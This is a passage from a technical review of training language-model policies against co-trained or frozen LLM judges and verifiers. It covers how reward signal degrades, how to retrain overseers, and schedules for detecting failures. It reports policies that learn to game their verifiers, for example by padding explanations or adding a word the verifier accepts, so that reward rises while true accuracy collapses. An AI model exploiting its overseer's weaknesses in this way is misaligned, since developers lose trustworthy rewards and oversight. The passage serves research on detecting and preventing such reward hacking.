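As a control, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, with two runs per policy. The larger policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The training recipe could therefore improve this policy, and it failed to improve under the judges because of their reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges can't be attributed to their reward. But the judges' reward did make it worse. Its accuracy fell from 33% to 2% under the smallest judge it faced, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and nothing similar happened with the answer key.

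Accuracy on the training problems was a misleading measure of learning. It rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings, but Wang checked four of these and found that the policy's random samples had mostly become more like its most likely answers, whose accuracy had barely changed. The answer-key runs showed the same early rise, so the rise is weak evidence of whether an overseer's reward is working.

### Judge quality or the capability gap?

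Wang asked whether false acceptance depends on the judge's quality or on how far the judge is ahead of the policy. The answer would affect how developers choose an overseer. A good judge might hold up against a range of policies if quality matters, but if the gap matters, the overseer has to improve whenever the policy does.

Judges with a higher AUC at the start were fooled less by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang measured the capability gap as the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both in log-odds. The gap's correlation with how much the judge was fooled was weaker, at −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34). But the interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00, so the experiment could not establish whether starting AUC or the gap better explains how much a judge is fooled. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's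 AUC minus one of two constants, which makes the two measures hard to tell apart.

One comparison that Wang chose in advance is evidence against the gap as an explanation. Qwen2.5-3B was further ahead of the smaller policy than Qwen2.5-7B was of the larger one, so its false-acceptance rate should have risen more slowly. Instead, the rate got halfway from its starting value to 1 about 3.5 times sooner.

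Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about a judge that is clearly weaker than its policy, the case that matters most for scalable oversight. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved nearly as many problems (58.5% versus 61%). It also came from a different model family, which could have affected the result.

### Retraining a judge on newer answers

If the policy has become too strong for the overseer, the obvious remedy is to train the overseer on newer answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with judges that were trained on true labels and not co-trained with a policy. They split the generators into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one, and used the same questions for both.

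Each test item was a pair of answers from one model, one correct and one wrong. A judge saw each pair in both orders and scored a point only if it picked the correct answer both times, so independent random guesses would score 25%. The table gives the judges' percentage scores on competition mathematics questions they had not seen in training.

| Judge | Trained on answers from | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
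|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Older models | 39.4 | 33.9 |
| | Older, then newer | 40.1 | 37.2 |
| | Newer models only | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Older models | 56.4 | 54.9 |
| | Older, then newer | 55.3 | 54.8 |
| | Newer models only | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | Older models | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| | Older, then newer | 66.8 | 66.1 |
| | Newer models only | 66.3 | 69.7 |

All three judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. Training a fresh judge on newer answers raised its score on them by 4 to 7 points. Continuing to train the old judge recovered about half of that gain for Llama, a sixth for Mistral-24B and none for Ministral. In another version, which let the judge move further from its starting point, both Mistral judges were worse at judging newer answers after the extra training than before it.

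Singh and colleagues conclude that, for the two Mistral judges, continual training removes most of the advantage of training a fresh judge. Their figures for unseen questions don't support this, because the fresh judges still score about 4 points higher on newer answers. Singh and colleagues also report that continual training narrowed the gap between a judge's scores on older and newer answers. For Mistral-24B, the gap shrank from 3.2 points to 0.8, but mostly because the score on older answers fell.

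The comparison isn't quite fair to continual training, because the old judge made one pass through the newer answers while the fresh judge made three. Each test also had only 2,500 pairs, so differences of a point or two could be chance. The results still somewhat support retraining the overseer from its original weights each round, as in the prover-verifier games. Applying them to an overseer that updates throughout a run, perhaps without true labels, is an inference.

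Judges also did better on questions they had trained on, even when the answers were new. The Mistral-24B judge trained only on newer answers scored 79.1% on familiar questions and 69.7% on unfamiliar ones. If a checkpoint grid used training problems, later overseers would have seen more of them, which could hide a real decline in their accuracy.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) provides related evidence from an evaluator and a policy that both start from Qwen3-8B and train in turn. After the policy's first update, the evaluator improved more when it trained on the new policy's responses than on the original policy's, and continuing to train on the old responses could make it worse. This comparison tests what the overseer should train on. A full checkpoint grid would also have each version of the overseer judge the same set of answers.

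### Control runs

A checkpoint grid can't show how the policy would have developed with a different reward. For that, a co-training experiment needs runs with a frozen overseer and runs with ground-truth reward, each repeated with several random seeds.

The frozen overseer should be a copy of the one that starts the co-trained run, and both runs should use the same initial policy, problems and number of training steps. The frozen run then shows what the policy learns when it trains against the first overseer throughout. If the first overseer has a J of 0.55 on the co-trained policy's last answers but only 0.15 on the last answers in the frozen run, going back to it would probably help only briefly. If one model plays both roles, the experimenter has to keep a separate frozen copy for judging, because the policy's updates would change the overseer even if its own training stopped.

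The final overseers from the two runs should also judge each other's policies, to show which overseer is better at catching the same mistakes.

In the ground-truth runs, the saved overseers judge the policy's answers but don't affect its reward. The policy gains nothing by fooling them, so any fall in J on its answers comes from the ordinary effects of training. For example, if J falls from 0.60 to 0.45 with ground-truth reward and to 0.25 with co-training, 0.15 of the 0.35 fall under co-training would have happened anyway. This comparison works best between policies of similar accuracy. Wang collected the kind of data it requires by recording the judges' scores during the answer-key runs without using them as reward. For tasks with no answer key, the experimenter can run this control only on a similar set of tasks that has one.

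Several seeds are necessary because runs with identical settings can turn out very differently. In one of Wang's four runs with Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller policy, false acceptance reached the midpoint between its starting value and 1 at step 119. It never reached that midpoint in the other three, which lasted 150 to 250 steps. Someone with only one of these runs could have concluded either that the judge was fairly safe or that it was failing. Judging more answers from one run makes J more precise for that run but doesn't show how the next run will go.

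Averaging across seeds can also be misleading. *COvolve* (2026), which trains policies alongside the environments that test them, warns that each run creates its own environments, so an average would mix scores from different tests. A checkpoint grid can use the same problems for every seed, but the policies' mistakes will still differ. It is better to calculate the change due to the overseer and the change due to the policy within each run, then compare them across seeds. If replacing the first overseer with the last changes J by −0.02, +0.01, −0.03 and −0.30 in four runs, the average of −0.085 doesn't describe any of them. Three overseers changed little and one got much worse, so the experimenter should find out what was different about that run.

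## How much lost signal can training tolerate, and when should a run be stopped?

A fall in J does not necessarily ruin a run. Training can work with a surprisingly poor overseer if its errors are random, but can fail with a much better one if the policy learns to produce the mistakes the overseer accepts.

### When the errors are random

An error is random in this sense if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Rad and colleagues used this assumption to work out how GRPO changes a policy. If p is the probability that the policy gets a problem wrong, their simplest model gives:

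rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if J is negative, the policy learns to be wrong.

The size of J affects only how fast the policy learns. Rad and colleagues estimate that at a J of 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect overseer but reaches the same end point. Learning is also slow when the policy nearly always or almost never solves the problem, and it can't start if p is exactly 1, because there are no correct answers to reinforce.

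A developer who knows both error rates can rescale the reward to undo the average loss of signal. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), this recovers the exact gradient if the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean reward, and an approximate one if it also divides by the standard deviation. But the correction amplifies noise more as J shrinks, and it assumes the errors are random.

### Where experiments depart from the theory

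The model assumes that the overseer accepts every wrong answer with the same probability and that training can continue as long as necessary. Rad and colleagues add that both error rates may drift if the overseer changes along with the policy, so the equation gives only the direction of learning at a given moment.

In their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on programming tasks, learning did reverse as J crossed zero. But noise also lowered the final score, because the training budget was fixed. At J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

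Some policies tolerate far more noise than this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives an average J of 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached without flips. Wrong answers earned more than correct ones on the flipped questions, so the policy must have carried over what it learned from the other questions. With half the questions flipped, average J was zero and the policy learned nothing.

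Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust. It collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that level. The damage also depends on how the errors are distributed. In another study in the survey, flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

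Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Training then settles at a balance that depends on J, so extra steps may not make up for a weak signal. In one experiment with this penalty, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though part of that drop may have come from other training settings.

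A policy can improve even when J is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether Qwen gained because training amplified existing habits, because it had already seen the test problems, or for some other reason. A rising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the overseer constrains the policy, and a control run with random rewards is worth including.

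### Errors the policy can learn to produce

Real overseers tend to repeat their mistakes on the same kinds of answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied what happens when a policy can learn to trigger such mistakes. They trained small models on decimal arithmetic, using an answer key with the same deliberate fault throughout training.

In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer, right or wrong, that contained a particular word. The word tended to appear with a method that gave wrong results, and training reinforced both. The policy ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% when it trained with a verifier that didn't have this fault. When the verifier accepted a different word, which the policy could add to valid reasoning, accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

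J never became negative in these runs, because the verifier still accepted every correct answer. Accuracy can collapse anyway, as in this invented example. A policy writes 1,000 answers, 900 of them in its ordinary style, and half of those 900 are correct. The other 100 have a feature that the verifier always accepts, but only one of them is correct.

The verifier accepts all 451 correct answers and 99 of the 549 wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. But an ordinary answer earns 0.50 on average, while an answer with the feature earns 1. If the policy can adopt the feature more easily than it can improve its arithmetic, training will push it to adopt the feature. Once every answer has the feature, accuracy is 1% and J is zero.

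J is an average over the wrong answers the policy gives now, and training favours whichever of them get accepted. Egashira and colleagues found that features that were common at the start led to collapse if answers with them were less likely than average to be correct, and to a plateau if such answers were more likely to be correct. Features that were rare at the start and whose answers were less likely to be correct usually disappeared.

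A verifier with a lower initial error rate can do more damage. One faulty verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the policy's accuracy plateaued. Another accepted near misses in only one direction, so it made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse, probably because the reward consistently pushed it to overestimate or to underestimate.

Systematic false rejections did less harm. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. This suggests that developers should worry more about a rise in false acceptance than about an equal rise in false rejection, even though both lower J by the same amount.

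### Is a cheap verifier good enough?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much a verifier's errors matter. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial requests. Frozen language models supplied the reward by checking each response against a list of criteria, and three frontier models scored the trained policies. On average, policies trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as the verifier scored within 0.01 of those trained with the best verifier in each test, although Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results.

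Agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict which verifier would train the best policy. On the medical tests, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 after training with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.46 after training with Grok.

A verifier with low agreement left the smallest policy well below its untrained score. A policy initialized from Qwen3-8B also ended below its untrained score when a copy of Qwen3-8B judged it. On the hard medical questions, that judge had an F1 of about 0.76 for agreement with the frontier models, the same as Gemma 4 26B, the judge used to train one of the best policies.

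Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a task where they could calculate the true reward. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by naming the facts that mattered. They trained the policy for 150 steps against frozen verifiers with different faults. Before training, they measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. The policy's true score started at 0.73.

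| Verifier's fault | Prefers worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Can't tell some related facts apart | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads 5% of facts at random | 4% | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of facts at random | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Doesn't penalize irrelevant facts | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |

The policy learned to pad its explanations when the verifier didn't penalize irrelevant facts. In one run, that verifier scored the final explanations at 0.94 when their true score was 0.67. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every explanation full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal. The policy trained with it still did slightly better than the one that learned to pad, even though this verifier was much worse at ranking explanations.

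Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that, for the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that score answers too generously do more damage than those that score them too harshly. They repeated the padding experiment in ten runs with different software and settings. Padding lowered the true score in all ten runs, clearly in seven. The drop was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

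The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a policy with a language-model judge, which was initially too generous but ranked explanations well. That policy scored 0.87, about the same as with the exact reward. The Plesner verifiers applied many criteria to each response, so some errors may have cancelled out, whereas the verifier that didn't penalize irrelevant facts consistently rewarded responses that included them.

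Training length probably doesn't explain the difference. Padding appeared within the first 50 steps, and Plesner and colleagues estimate grading time for 96,000 responses, which suggests their runs lasted longer than 150 steps. But the frontier models that scored their policies might share weaknesses with the cheap verifiers, so they could have missed some damage. A cheap verifier is worth trying if it ranks answers to the same prompt well, but a good score before training does not make it safe to use throughout the run.

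### Retraining a verifier on true outcomes

If the verifier's errors change during training, the developer can retrain it on true outcomes as the run proceeds. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on short programming problems. Their verifier was a simple regression model that predicted a program's test performance from features of its code. They trained it on 1,600 programs that they had run, then used its predictions as the reward for 400 steps of GRPO.

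In one run, the verifier stayed frozen. In two others, the researchers retrained it every 25 steps on 10% of the policy's recent programs, which made it a co-trained overseer. One of these verifiers learned from actual test results and the other from a language model's estimates. A fourth run used the tests themselves as the reward. The table gives averages over the last 25 steps.

| Source of the reward | Reward the policy received | True reward |
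|---|---:|---:|
| Frozen verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Verifier retrained on a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Verifier retrained on true outcomes | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Tests | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Retraining on true outcomes recovered 84% of the gap between the frozen verifier and the tests, while retraining on the language model's poor labels still recovered 57%. These are single runs with a very simple verifier, so the percentages could easily change with another seed or a larger model.

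The frozen run's true reward reached 0.617 before it collapsed, which is higher than the final true reward of any of the four runs. Stopping at the right moment might have helped more than retraining, but the developer would have needed true outcomes to know when to stop. Even the run that used the tests fell from a peak of 0.687 to 0.460, so the verifier can't have caused all of the decline.

Reddy and Karmakar also found that the verifier's average error on the newly tested programs had almost no correlation (0.06) with the gap between the verifier's reward and the true reward. They had hoped this error would warn of reward hacking. In a separate test, they showed a language-model judge a record of its past mistakes, and its scores became less accurate. Training a small model to correct the scores worked much better.

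True outcomes may help less if the developer uses them only as an occasional reward. Egashira and colleagues kept their faulty verifier unchanged and replaced its reward with the answer key's on some steps. Using the key every 10 steps got the policy past most of a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. The policy kept producing the feature that the verifier wrongly accepted, because nothing had corrected the verifier. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but retraining the overseer seems a better use of scarce labels when it can learn from them.

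### Matching the response to the cause

Together, the tests from the earlier sections can narrow down why J has fallen. The table is inferred from how each test works, and most of the evidence for them comes from frozen judges.

| Cause | Planted errors | Conclusion swaps | Hidden labels | Evidence tests | Checkpoint grid | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer defers to the policy | Accepts those in the policy's style | Verdict rarely changes | More false acceptances | Evidence matters less when the answer seems to come from the policy | Later overseers do worse on the same answers | Roll back and rebalance the overseer's data |
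| Overseer accepts everything | Accepts even blatant errors | Accepts both versions | Both acceptance rates near 1 | Neither evidence nor source matters | Later overseers do worse on every policy's answers | Roll back and rebalance |
| Overseer rejects everything | Rejects errors and correct controls | Rejects both versions | Both acceptance rates near 0 | Neither evidence nor source matters | Later overseers do worse on every policy's answers | Roll back and rebalance |
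| Policy's errors got harder | Catches old errors, misses new ones | Catches mismatches, accepts well-argued wrong answers | More false acceptances | Responds to simple evidence, misses subtle evidence | All overseers do worse on later policies' answers | Fresh labels or a stronger overseer |
| Policy found a weakness | Accepts errors that use it | Accepts either version if the weakness is present | False acceptances share a feature | Evidence stops mattering when the feature is present | Overseers with the weakness fail on later answers | Stop, fix the overseer, then roll back the policy |

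Lost signal can have several causes at once. A policy that has learned to exploit a lenient overseer may keep behaving the same way after the overseer improves, so the developer may have to roll back both models. Rebalancing the overseer's data won't fix wrong labels, and a stronger overseer won't help if it has the same weakness. If J has fallen but AUC has not, moving the acceptance threshold may be enough.

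A run should stop at once if true accuracy falls while reward rises, because more training will probably make the policy worse. It should also stop if J can no longer be distinguished from zero within prompts. Continuing is reasonable if J is low but steady, the errors look random, and the budget allows for slower learning. A rapid rise in false acceptance is more worrying than a steady low J, even if J is still fairly high, because the policy may have just found an exploit.

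### A testing schedule

Before training starts, the developer should measure J and AUC on the initial policy's answers, run each of the other tests once, and write down what result will trigger each response, since a bad result is easy to explain away once a run looks successful. None of these experiments supports a universal cutoff, but a developer whose initial J is 0.60 might, for example, investigate at 0.50 and pause at 0.30, where random-error theory predicts that learning takes about twice as long as at 0.60.

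How often to test depends on how fast a policy can find a weakness. In one of the arithmetic experiments, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Gupta and Joshi report that in another experiment, 5 of 10 runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly into a fixed exploit within about 170 steps. They also report that policies exploited six of eight biases that researchers had planted in judges, taking between 68 and 478 steps. If tests are 200 steps apart, a policy could find a weakness and fully exploit it between two tests.

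A reasonable schedule would be:

1. Every 10 to 25 steps, test the overseer on a fixed set of planted errors and correct controls.
2. Every 50 steps, label a fresh sample of the policy's answers, calculate J, and read some of the wrong answers that the overseer accepted.
3. After a warning, run the swaps, the evidence tests and the four corners of the checkpoint grid to find the cause.
4. At the end of the run, open a reserve set of problems that has played no part in any decision.

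Frequent testing produces false alarms. With 20 tests, dividing the 5% significance level by 20 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 80% to 70% then takes about 550 separate planted errors per checkpoint, up from 290.

A less demanding approach is to pause after the first alarm and repeat the test on new planted errors, using both the first and current overseers to judge them. If the two tests are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm is at most 0.25% per check, or about 5% over 20 checks. But requiring both tests to detect a fall also makes a real one more likely to be missed. Two tests with 80% power both detect it only 64% of the time, although a lasting fall may still be detected at the next check.

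The reserve set is necessary because any measurement used to guide the run becomes less independent. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true J of 0.60, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.025. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will average about 0.65, so a developer who reports the best checkpoint's score will overstate J by about 0.05. Scoring that checkpoint on a new set of labels would give about 0.60.

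Training the overseer on the labels is worse because the labels then influence both models, since the overseer's verdicts are used to reward the policy. Any true outcomes used for retraining must therefore come from different problems than those used for measurement. A developer who has used the reserve set to decide whether to stop, roll back or choose a checkpoint also needs a new one for the final measurement, though the old set can still serve for routine tests.
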